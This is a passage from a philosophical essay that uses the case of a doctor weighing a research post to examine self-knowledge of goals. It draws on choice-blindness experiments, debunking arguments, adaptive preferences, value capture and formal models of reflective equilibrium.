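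Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Some people justified their choice by features that only the wrong face had. A few instead praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they had kept some trace of their real reason. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that researchers have widely replicated the effect, including for consumer and moral choices.

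Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral attitudes are reversed. Moral attitudes are closer to final goals. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements but not the ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When participants read out and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

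People were more likely to correct a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement. Even so, they missed about 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

A recent study gives reason to think that people noticed more than they reported. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer later showed them the wrong photograph in eight trials. They reported about 56% of these swaps. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and they seldom picked a trial without a swap. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and the participants' pupils had widened even at swaps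 they didn't report.

Ten participants never said anything about the wrong pictures, but nine of them told the researchers they had thought the pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had gone along with it and made up reasons. They knew what they had chosen and were being cooperative.

The results were weaker for faces in the second experiment, where 23 people picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils still widened, but they may have registered the mismatch without knowing about it. Grassi and colleagues also gave people five seconds to look and used no sleight of hand, so a swap was easier to notice than in the original studies. Hall and colleagues say that their participants had easy ways to correct an answer and seemed surprised to learn of the trick. Probably some of the people in the earlier studies noticed and kept quiet and others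 didn't notice, but nobody knows the proportions.

### From stockings to lifelong commitments

Most of these experiments concern choices that took seconds and mattered little. Ana has thought about research for years, discussed it with friends, made plans around it and turned other things down for it, so she would notice if the hospital sent her a contract for an accounting job. The moral survey is the best evidence that the problem extends to things people care about, but its participants were rating a sentence on a clipboard, and their answers had no consequences.

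But Ana can still be mistaken despite years of familiarity. People learn to tell two motives apart when the motives lead to different choices. If everything that brought Ana closer to a discovery also brought her praise, then after ten years she might know no better than she did at twenty which of the two she wanted. So I think the experiments give more reason to doubt Ana's explanation of her goal than the goal itself. She can be fairly confident that she wants something close to scientific research, but she should be less confident that she wants it for its own sake, and even less confident about when and why she began to.

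### When there is no definite goal to find

So far I have assumed that Ana has a definite goal and might misread it, but she might not have one. Some of the people in the park may have failed to notice that their stated view of email surveillance had been reversed because they had no settled view to misread.

Katherine feels that there is a fact about whether she wants another child and that she needs to discover it. She may be right, but she could feel the same way if there were no such fact. She could also be ambivalent, with two definite desires that conflict. Lawlor observes that people rarely stay ambivalent for long, because they or someone else will ask which they want more. Under that pressure, they may make a decision and mistake it for a discovery.

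The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks this is partly how emotions and desires work. As Lawlor presents his view, people help to shape what they feel by putting it into words, though they can't make a feeling into anything they like, because the description has to strike them as right. If Ana's attraction to research is still fairly shapeless, calling it a desire for discovery could help to turn it into one.

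The difference affects what Ana should do next. If she wants esteem but has hidden this from herself, more evidence should help, and different kinds of evidence should start to support the same answer. If she has no definite goal, the evidence will keep supporting different answers, and her own answer will depend on how she words the question. She would then do better to work out a more specific goal, as Richardson suggests, than to keep searching for one. A month may be too short to tell the two cases apart, and some of her values may be too vague for even ideal reflection to settle.

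### Checks that do not rely on introspection alone

Ana can start with what she has given up. Suppose she spent two summers working unpaid in a laboratory while her friends travelled. That choice is better evidence than her word that something about research mattered more to her than a holiday. It doesn't show what that something was, because the summers also pleased her professor and improved her CV. A sacrifice that nobody knew about and that did nothing for her career would be stronger evidence of her final goals.

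Sacrifices can create an attachment as well as reveal one. The people who wrote essays against their own opinions came to agree more with what they had written, and Ana may have come to love research partly because she had given up two summers for it. That wouldn't make her love any less real now, but it does make the summers poor evidence of what she wanted before them.

Ana can also ask people who know her. A colleague may have noticed that she stays late to look up an odd test result and finds excuses to miss research meetings. Friends can see patterns that she has explained away, and they are less invested in her story about herself. But they see only what she does, not what she thinks about on a night shift. In Morris and colleagues' studies, observers who saw every choice still knew less than the people who had made the choices. Friends may also have heard her talk about discovery so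 often that they repeat what she has said. She would learn more by asking two of them separately what she seems to enjoy than by asking whether she really wants to be a scientist.

Then she can imagine that she works out why the kidney disease progresses, but another group gets all the credit by mistake and nobody ever learns of her part in it. If she still feels that the years were well spent, that is some evidence that she wants the discovery for its own sake. She can also imagine becoming famous for a result that she privately knows is wrong. If that appeals to her more than the first case, she has probably misdescribed her goal.

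Being disappointed in the first case wouldn't prove that she cares only about credit. She could want both things for their own sake, or be angry at the injustice. She is also only imagining how she would feel, and people often get such predictions wrong.

Real news avoids that last problem. Lawlor mentions that people sometimes learn what they wanted from their delight or disappointment at unexpected news. Ana can remember how she felt the last time a rival group published a finding about the disease she treats. If she read the paper straight through with pleasure, she probably cares about understanding the disease. If she first felt a pang that the finding wasn't hers, she may want to be the one who finds the answer. That is still a desire for discovery, but it differs from a desire to understand, and it would be harder to satisfy while working on a hospital ward.

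## Does the origin of a goal count against it?

Ana formed her ambition at university, in a department that ranked its members every year by how many papers they had published. She now wonders whether she wants to make a discovery mainly because of that ranking, and whether she should drop the goal if so. Asking where a goal came from is a quick check, but it's easy to conclude too much from the answer.

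### What a debunking argument can establish

An argument that undermines a belief by explaining how someone came to hold it is called a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form:

- Some process explains why a person believes something.
- That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
- So the person isn't justified in believing it.

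The simplest off-track process is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. Most are less random. For example, a doting mother may admire whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much.

The argument has to be about Ana's belief that a discovery is worth making, because a goal isn't itself a belief. If she would have picked up that belief from the department whether or not it was true, her holding it is no evidence that it is true.

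This conclusion is about Ana's evidence and doesn't show that discoveries are worthless. Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can't show a belief to be false, and that people on both sides of a dispute may have beliefs with causes that don't track the truth. He mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Anyone who rejected those views because of the disease would be ignoring the reasons Marx gave for them, a mistake known as the genetic fallacy.

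Final goals are more vulnerable to debunking than Marx's theory, because there may be no further reasons for them to examine. If Ana wanted to make a discovery for the money, she could check whether discoveries make money, wherever she got the idea. But if she wants to make one for its own sake, her sense that it matters may be most of the evidence she has.

The premise about causes is hard to satisfy, though, because an off-track cause must leave no room for a process that would track the truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but this doesn't discredit his belief in relativity. Similarly, if the list only got Ana into a laboratory, where she saw for herself what research was like, it doesn't discredit her goal. She may also be wrong about what the list did, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest, so her story about the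 department is partly a guess.

### Evolution

The most ambitious debunking arguments start from evolution. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues against realists about value on the grounds that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. An animal that took danger as a reason to approach would soon have died without passing on that tendency. Across times and cultures, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. Chimpanzees seem to respond to some of the same things.

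Street thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies shaped what people later judged on reflection. She doesn't claim that people inherit their considered opinions. If human beings had evolved to be more like social insects, they would presumably value their own survival mainly for its use to the community.

Realists have to say how this influence relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street says, forming values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. A realist can reply that people also reflect on their values, which is like having a compass. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgments against others, so if nearly all of them were mistaken to begin with, comparing them won't correct the error.

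Realists might instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was worth doing. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. The tendency to return favours, for example, could have spread because it led to useful cooperation, whether or not anyone truly has reason to return a favour. She argues that this explanation is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people make these judgments and not others.

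Street's challenge is serious, but it depends on how much evolution explains. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* offers the realist reply that if people sometimes come to a moral belief by recognising good reasons for it, an explanation that leaves this out is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. This doesn't settle the matter, because Street would ask how people acquired the ability to recognise those reasons. Kahane adds that values differ too much between cultures for evolution to explain all of them straightforwardly. If it explains only some, people should lose confidence in each value in proportion to how much evolution influenced it, though he expects this to affect a great many values.

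Peter Singer uses evolution more selectively in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but would refuse to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, even though that would also kill one to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. People who approved of the harm in these cases also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

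Singer suggests that human ancestors could kill only at close range, so people evolved a strong reaction to pushing someone but none to pulling a switch. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a method of killing has existed, so he sees little point in looking for a principle that justifies both reactions. He accepts that Greene's early data can't prove a moral view without further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that wide versions of reflective equilibrium let background theories bear on people's judgments. These versions can therefore accommodate arguments like Singer's.

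Singer thinks evolution doesn't discredit the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, because that judgment comes from reason instead. Kahane doubts that Singer can make this exception. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his yard is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if evolution discredits people's concern for those close to them, extending that concern to everyone doesn't justify it.

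Singer's argument is most persuasive when people react to a feature they wouldn't defend as important. Ana could use it if what excites her about research is seeing her name move up a list, since she probably wouldn't claim that this matters for its own sake.

A general appeal to evolution helps her much less. Evolution may well have shaped her curiosity, her sympathy for patients and her wish for other people's respect. An argument that lowers her confidence in all of these equally doesn't help her decide whether to take the post. She needs an explanation that changes her confidence in one goal more than in the others.

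### Options out of reach

People can also come to want something because they couldn't have anything else. Elster (1983) calls a preference that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. His title, *Sour Grapes*, comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's belief is false, but Richard Holton notes in a preface to the 2016 edition that the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes instead, which would have left him with no false belief to correct.

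Elster raises this as a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. These utilitarians would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he says he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

This kind of adjustment can make a goal look better by making the alternatives look worse. Suppose Ana decided at twenty-five that hospital rotas ruled out having children, and soon began to find family life dull. Discovery would then seem more important to her, although she had learned nothing new about it.

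Adjusting your goals to your limits isn't always a bad sign. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to want only what he can have. Elster calls this character planning and distinguishes it from what the fox does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains the difference. Having a cause doesn't set the fox's preference apart, since the Stoic's has one too. Forming unconsciously isn't enough to make a preference suspect either, because hunger usually forms that way.

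Asking whether people approve of a preference on reflection isn't enough either. Colburn uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Her disapproval seems more suspect than the desire itself.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox couldn't go on finding the grapes sour if he admitted to himself that he does so because they are out of reach, whereas the Stoic can say exactly why he gave up wanting them.

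Other philosophers study adaptive preferences, such as those of people who have come to accept oppression or poverty, and disagree about what has gone wrong. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, favours defining these preferences by their effect on well-being. She worries that outsiders who call deprived people less autonomous will discount what those people say about their own lives. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, still ties these preferences to autonomy, but looks at the options a person had rather than the one she came to prefer.

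Terlazzo's approach is probably the easiest for Ana to apply, since she can list the careers that were open to her at twenty. As a medical student she had several, so she is less likely to have settled on research because she lacked other options. Her view of family life is more doubtful by this test.

### Measures that take over

In value capture, an institution supplies the goal ready-made. Nguyen (2024) says in *Value Capture* that this happens when someone's values are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings offer a simple, explicit version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted. He describes a couple who wore step counters on holiday with friends, and skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough that day.

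He also draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into rankings of American law schools. Before a magazine began publishing the rankings, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, which often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

Sometimes people know that their values have changed, as when someone takes a job for love of the work and ends up caring only about the pay. Nguyen suspects that a less obvious kind of change, application capture, is just as common. An academic may still say she values truth and understanding, but judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Ana could have the same problem, and her description of her goal wouldn't reveal it, because she would still call the goal "discovery" while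 measuring it by the number of papers.

Using a measure doesn't always involve capture. Someone who wants to be healthier might aim for a number of steps but still judge that target by whether it helps her health, changing it if she doesn't feel better after a few months.

The measure is usually a poor substitute because institutions need figures that strangers can collect, compare and add up. Nguyen illustrates this with the historian Theodore Porter's example of English land measures. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge it. Distant officials can use acres much more easily, but they can't work out from the acreage alone how many families the land will feed. Similarly, a department can compare a kidney researcher with a physicist by counting their papers, because the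 count leaves out what each of them found.

Nguyen doesn't mind that people get values from outside, so his argument isn't quite a debunking one. A friend taught him to love jazz, and over the years he worked out for himself what he loved in it. He worries about values that people take on and never adjust in light of their own experience. This can happen even to people who chose the measure knowingly. He accepts that it's sometimes worthwhile despite the drawbacks, for instance when many people need a common target for cutting carbon emissions.

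If he is right, Ana should care less about where her goal came from than about what she has done with it since. Unlike a debunking argument, his argument can also show that a captured goal may be a bad one for her to have, since nobody designed it with her in mind.

### Every goal comes from somewhere

Ana might object that her love of medicine also has an outside cause, since her teachers praised her bedside manner just as they praised her laboratory work. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a goal, she would have no reason to trust any of her goals, including her wish for better ones.

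But a debunking argument works only if the cause of a goal would have produced it whatever the goal was worth. When Ana's teachers sent her onto the wards, she could find out whether she disliked looking after people. She had no such chance with research, a goal she took from a list on a wall.

A goal with a bad origin can also become worth pursuing later, as Kate's love of surgery might in Schmidtz's example. Kahane allows that someone may form a belief for a bad reason, look for good ones and keep the belief because of what she finds. He distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the original bad influence also determines which reasons she settles on. The two can feel the same, so it helps to ask whether anything that happened later could have counted against the goal. If Ana would have explained away every dull week in the laboratory, the interesting weeks are only weak evidence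 for her goal.

Subjectivists have a more radical reply. Kahane points out that debunking arguments assume there are truths about value for people to miss. For a subjectivist, caring isn't an attempt to track such truths, so it can't fail to do so. Street concludes from her own argument that people should give up realism about value rather than their values.

This protects Ana's goal less than it seems to. A subjectivist can still say that the department misled her about whether she cares about discoveries, though not that it misled her about how much a discovery is worth. Nguyen's criticism doesn't depend on realism either, because it concerns how well a value suits the person who lives by it.

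### What Ana can ask about her department

Ana can first ask what she would have wanted if the department had ranked people by something else. If she thinks she would have become just as keen on patents or grant money, her ambition at twenty is almost no evidence about whether discovery is worthwhile.

She should then look for support that doesn't depend on the list. She has worked for three years on a ward where, we can suppose, nobody counts papers, and she still stays late to look up odd test results. A goal that came only from the ranking would probably have faded by now, though it could have lasted out of habit.

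She can also apply Colburn's idea by saying the unflattering explanation aloud: "I want this because I wanted to be higher on the list." If the goal loses its appeal when she takes that explanation seriously, the influence was probably covert. If it still appeals to her, she has learned less, because people can keep wanting something after they stop believing in their reasons for it.

To find out whether the measure has replaced her goal, she can imagine spending the ten years on either thirty papers that fill small gaps or three that explain why the kidney disease progresses. If she prefers the three but feels she would have to apologise for them, the department's standard is still affecting how she judges her work. The research group may count papers when it decides whose contract to renew, so she should ask before she accepts. If it does, she would have a practical reason to publish, but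 she wouldn't have to treat the count as her goal.

Finally, she should ask the same questions about staying in medicine. Hospitals have their own rankings and ways of praising people, and fear of losing a secure job could make research look less attractive than it is. If both goals have equally doubtful origins, their origins give her no reason to choose one over the other.

Suppose she finds that the list shaped her idea of success but that her curiosity about the disease has other sources. Then the department's influence is no reason to give up research. She can keep her goal of understanding the disease and stop counting papers.

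## How does reflective equilibrium test a goal, and what can a short version show?

Even if Ana sets her department's ranking aside, she may still find that her opinions about discovery conflict. Reflective equilibrium is a method for finding and resolving such conflicts. A person compares her judgments with the principles she accepts and revises whichever seems weaker until the two are consistent. Philosophers also use the term for the consistency she reaches at the end.

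Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference. He thought people should amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls named the method and used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later worked out what it should take from other fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. People mostly use it to work out what is just or right, but they can use it in the same way to work out what is worth pursuing.

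### Collecting judgments

The method starts from considered judgments, which are evaluative judgments people make in conditions that help them judge well. For Rawls, this means the person knows enough about the case, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer.

Ana can meet the first two conditions by reading about the post and by not working on her list after a bad shift. The third is harder to meet, since her next ten years depend on the answer. She can partly meet it by imagining a stranger in her place. Suppose she thinks a stranger's unsuccessful years in a laboratory were well spent, but that her own would be a waste. Either the two cases differ in some way she should be able to name, or her interests have affected one of the judgments.

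Rawls also leaves out judgments that people make hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to keep them. Someone with far-right commitments may feel a faint pull towards equality and liberty, and if he discards every faint judgment, he may have nothing left to set against his confident ones. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter. So Ana should probably write down her weak suspicion that she would miss the wards, and note that she isn't sure.

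### Ana's two judgments

Two of the judgments on her list concern discovery. She thinks a discovery would matter even if nobody ever credited her with it. She also thinks her years would be wasted if a rival group published first.

Next she needs a principle that accounts for these judgments. She tries "discovery is worth pursuing for its own sake", where discovery means finding out how something works. The principle fits her first judgment, because a person can find something out without getting any credit. It doesn't fit the second, because under this principle a rival's paper wouldn't make her years a waste. She would still have found out how something works.

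She can change the principle to "Being the first to find something out is worth pursuing for its own sake", which agrees with both judgments, since someone who gets no credit may still have been first. Or she can keep the principle and give up the second judgment. She would then say that a rival's paper would disappoint her bitterly but wouldn't make the years a waste.

Either change restores agreement, but each leaves her with a different goal. If she wants to be first, she should worry about how many other groups are working on the disease, and a problem that nobody else has studied might suit her better. If she wants to find out how the disease works, competitors hardly matter. Before she noticed the conflict, she would have called both goals "discovery".

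### Narrow and wide versions

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match the judgments she started with and makes only minor corrections. This favours being first, because Ana can then keep both her judgments. But the method would mostly organize what she already thought, and neither Rawls nor Daniels recommends stopping there.

In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers other principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories such as those in psychology and economics. She may have to give up any of her judgments, including those she was surest of. Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically, and Michael DePaul thinks someone could undergo a moral conversion and adopt a worldview like Marx's or Nietzsche's. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments slightly more protection and thinks people shouldn't drop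 them without a reason, because a set of beliefs can become coherent just by leaving out whatever doesn't fit.

In the wide version, Ana also considers facts about how science works. A single study may be wrong, so a second group that independently reaches the same result gives more reason to believe it. This counts against her view that a team that comes second has wasted its time. She can also consider her suspicion that she wants to be first because of the list on the department's wall, which is a reason to trust the second judgment less.

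Daniels adds an independence constraint, which says that a background theory must not rest on the same judgments as the principle it supports. Suppose Ana backs her principle with a theory that adding to knowledge gives a life meaning, but she believes the theory only because an uncredited discovery seems to her to matter. Then she has counted one judgment twice. The point about second studies meets the constraint, because people can accept it whatever they think about credit.

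DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, since anyone who made up her background beliefs to suit her judgments wouldn't be following the method. But Daniels seems more worried about coincidence than cheating. A principle can fit a few judgments by accident, just as a scientific generalisation can fit a few observations. Checking the principle against an independent theory helps to expose this, and so does looking at more cases. Ana has only two judgments about discovery so far, so she has reason to do both.

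Agreement also requires that some of a person's beliefs support or explain others. Daniels makes this point in an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he calls consistency a weak requirement. Ana's beliefs that discovery is worthwhile and that her kitchen needs painting don't contradict each other, but neither gives her any reason to hold the other.

### A formal model

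"Support" and "agreement" are vague, and critics have doubted that anyone could make the method precise. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model of it that a computer can run. The model has a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

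An achievement function scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

- **Account** is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The score falls for every commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and falls less for every implication that the person hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity** is higher when a few principles imply many sentences.
- **Faithfulness** falls when the person drops or denies commitments she started with. She can add new ones at no cost.

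The total is a weighted average of the three. In the main examples, account has a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

The person first holds her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest total. Then she holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest total. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the total never falls and that the process always ends. It may not reach the best combination of theory and commitments, because each step changes only one of them. They call a combination a full equilibrium if it has the highest possible total and the theory implies exactly the sentences the person accepts.

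Ana's conflict is small enough to work through the first step by hand. Her two judgments and two rival principles make four sentences. One principle is that finding something out is worthwhile whoever gets there first. It implies that an uncredited discovery matters and that her years wouldn't be a waste. The other is that only being first is worthwhile, which implies both of her judgments.

The account score is 1 − x², where x is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences. Each theory gets a penalty of 0.6 because it implies two things Ana hasn't yet accepted: its own principle and the denial of the other one. "Finding out" gets a further penalty of 1 for contradicting her judgment about the wasted years. The account scores are therefore 0.98 for "being first" and 0.84 for "finding out". The theories are equally systematic, and faithfulness doesn't depend on the theory, so "being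 first" has the higher overall score.

Suppose Ana thinks of a student who works out an old theorem for himself, and judges that he has done something worthwhile for its own sake. The "finding out" account implies this judgment, and the "being first" account contradicts it. The table shows how the accounts' scores change when she adds this judgment, and then another like it.

| Judgments Ana starts with | Finding out | Being first |
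|---|---|---|
| Her original two | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| With the student | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With another case like the student | 0.93 | 0.81 |

In the last row, "finding out" wins. In the next step, Ana gives up her judgment about the wasted years, because she gains more on account than she loses on faithfulness. Adding two cases has reversed the result, although she has learned nothing new about research.

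This version of the model treats every judgment as equally firm, which Beisbart and colleagues recognise as a simplification. A real person might reasonably keep one judgment she is sure of and give up three that she isn't. How conservative the model is depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, which bears on some critics' complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the person should set the weights.

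### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Beisbart and colleagues ran their model from 500 random sets of commitments on a topic with seven sentences. In 95% of runs, the process reached the best possible total for its starting point, and 75% of these end points were full equilibria.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely, with 576,000 setups and topics of six to nine sentences. In two of the four versions they compared, a person can survey every possible theory or set of commitments when choosing one. In the other two, she can change her mind about only one sentence at a time, which the report's introduction presents as a form of bounded rationality.

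In the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, the versions with the wider search ended at the best total 73–76% of the time, compared with 33–54% for those that changed one sentence at a time. The narrower versions also did worse as topics grew. The report's *Summary* suggests that they may miss improvements that require changing two things at once. But the results depended heavily on the weights. When systematicity counted for more than account, one of the two narrower versions did as well as the wider ones.

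Ana has far more than nine opinions about her life, and she will mostly revise them one at a time. So she could easily reach a point where no single change seems to help, although a better combination exists. Trying some changes in pairs may help. For example, giving up the wish to be first might seem pointless while she assumes that research means joining this group, but make sense once she drops that assumption too.

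Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to test whether people end up agreeing. Even one person may not get a single answer, because she can break ties in different ways. Of 13,621 setups that led to at least one full equilibrium, 10,440 (about 77%) led to only one. People with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach exactly one full equilibrium, but both reached the same one in only 648 (about 27%).

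The method still brought people closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria, so the method rules out most combinations of views.

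But it didn't rule out any single view. For every sentence on every topic, some equilibria included it and others included its negation. This matters more to Ana, because "a discovery is worth ten years of my life" would be one sentence on her list. Someone with different starting opinions could follow the method just as carefully and reject that sentence.

Freivogel points out that the people in his simulations never learn each other's conclusions, and that real people might reconsider if they did. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled communities and found it surprisingly hard for them to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one. These simulations use artificial reasoners, so they don't show how often humans would agree, but they make it doubtful that the method alone would lead everyone to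 the same goals.

### Coherent mistakes

A person's judgments could be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. Richard Brandt, who proposed a rival method, objected that being confident of a value judgment doesn't make it credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgment is that morality requires killing at random. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments wouldn't exclude this one.

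Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, accept that coherence can't create credibility from nothing. They think it can add to credibility that some judgments already have, so at least some of the judgments that survive must have a little credibility apart from coherence. They also think background theories can expose bad judgments. For example, many people feel that black is due at roulette after a run of reds, but they can't keep believing this once they accept probability theory.

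The gambler's mistake is an easy case because probability theory is very well established. Ana has no similarly established theory for working out which of her judgments about worthwhile lives are reliable. She can use specific findings to challenge specific judgments, as she did with the list on the wall, but she has to trust many others without such evidence.

Beisbart and Brun add that justification never guarantees truth, and they connect reflective equilibrium with understanding a subject rather than knowing truths about it. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it won't reassure a realist who wants to know whether discovery is worth ten years. Subjectivists have less to worry about, because a coherent account of what Ana cares about gets her much closer to the answer they want.

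Other people's judgments provide a partial check. The philosopher Alice Baderin recommends using the public's judgments about particular cases, because philosophers' own judgments may already reflect the principles they want to test. Ana could describe the rival's paper to a colleague without giving her opinion, and ask whether the second team wasted its time. The colleague may share her prejudices because they trained in the same profession, so a patient or a cousin might be a better choice.

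### Several equilibria, or an empty method

Rawls accepted that the same person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she starts and how her reflection happens to go. The tie in the second row of the table is a small example. Beisbart and Brun reply that any theory of justification faces this problem. For example, physicists have several rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better than the others in some respects, but that would be an odd reason to look for a new theory of justification.

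Unlike physicists, who can leave the question open for another generation, Ana has a month. She should first check whether the two equilibria lead to different answers about the post. If they don't, she doesn't need to break the tie. If they do, she can adapt T. M. Scanlon's advice about disagreements between people by tracing the two lines of thought back to where they separated and asking whether she made a worse decision on one of them.

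Another complaint is that wide reflective equilibrium isn't much of a method. Whenever a critic shows that some kind of judgment is unreliable, defenders can add the finding to their background theories and carry on. Singer calls the result "close to vacuous", and Raz says it takes people back to ordinary philosophical argument.

Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but not very damaging. In his view, the method still forbids people to declare any class of judgments justified in advance or to exclude any class of considered judgments. Beisbart and Brun also require people to look for a systematic theory, so they can't just relabel their existing opinions as principles.

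These rules exclude some ways of reasoning, but Ana mainly wants to know which side of a conflict to give up, and she can't work that out from the rules. In the formal model, the answer depends on the weights, which she would have to choose herself. So the method is better for finding where she needs an argument than for supplying one.

### Order and wording

Judgments can also depend on things that nobody thinks are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgments changed with the order of the cases (an order effect) and the wording of the cases (a framing effect). Neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced these effects.

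Defenders of the method reply that a person can learn about these effects from psychology and compensate for them. The experiment weakens this reply because it suggests that knowing a subject well and thinking hard about it aren't enough.

Ana can at least check for these effects without having to resist them. She could write each case on a card, judge the cases in one order, and judge them again a week later in reverse. In the second round, she could also replace "a waste" with "less worthwhile than I had hoped". If her judgment about the rival's paper changes, she shouldn't rely much on it. If it stays the same, she has learned less, since she may just remember her first answer.

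### A version that fits into a month

Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the full method, which would mean considering all the relevant arguments and every principle that might plausibly fit one's judgments. He compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals and claimed only that this brought him closer to the ideal. Beisbart and Brun also treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approximate, but they admit that philosophers have hardly studied what makes a step count as progress towards it. In the formal model, the total never falls from one step to the next as long as the list of sentences and the starting commitments stay the same. This guarantee doesn't cover changes such as the two cases Ana added, which reversed her result.

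A short version of reflective equilibrium is better at finding mistakes than at showing that there aren't any. If one of Ana's principles contradicts one of her judgments, she has to change at least one of them, no matter how much longer she reflects. If she finds no contradiction, she may just not have looked far enough. After a few evenings, she could fairly conclude that she had been using "discovery" for more than one goal, but not that the goal she kept was worth ten years.

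Ana can save time by considering only enough cases to tell a few possible goals apart, rather than trying to build a complete theory of what makes lives worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the method without principles, in which a person only has to bring her general and particular judgments into line with each other.

Ana also has to decide which conflicts to examine first. Beisbart and Brun don't expect anyone to find a general rule for this, and people with limited time can't try every order. But Ana has an offer to answer, so she can start with the conflicts that could change her answer. For example, she thinks doctors who leave the wards for research do nothing wrong, but she feels that she would be deserting her own patients. How she settles this could decide whether she takes the post. She also believes scientists shouldn't care about fame, yet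 she likes seeing her name on a conference programme. That conflict can wait, because she would probably give the group the same answer however she settled it.

It makes sense to start with any conflict that could change her answer and that a single case might settle. The one about the rival may qualify. Suppose Ana would beat the rival by one day. She would be first, but everyone would have had the answer the next day anyway. If ten years' work for a day's lead seems absurd to her, then being first isn't quite what she wants either.

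This reaction fits another principle, that adding to what people know is worth pursuing for its own sake. The principle also fits her original two judgments reasonably well, because an uncredited discovery adds something and a team that publishes second usually adds much less. It doesn't explain why she approves of the student with his old theorem, so she may also value finding things out.

If adding to knowledge is a large part of what she wants, she should ask the research group who else is working on the disease and how soon they are likely to solve it without her. The post offers her less of what she wants than she had assumed if three large laboratories are already close, and more if nobody else is trying.

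## Would a better-informed version of you keep the goal?
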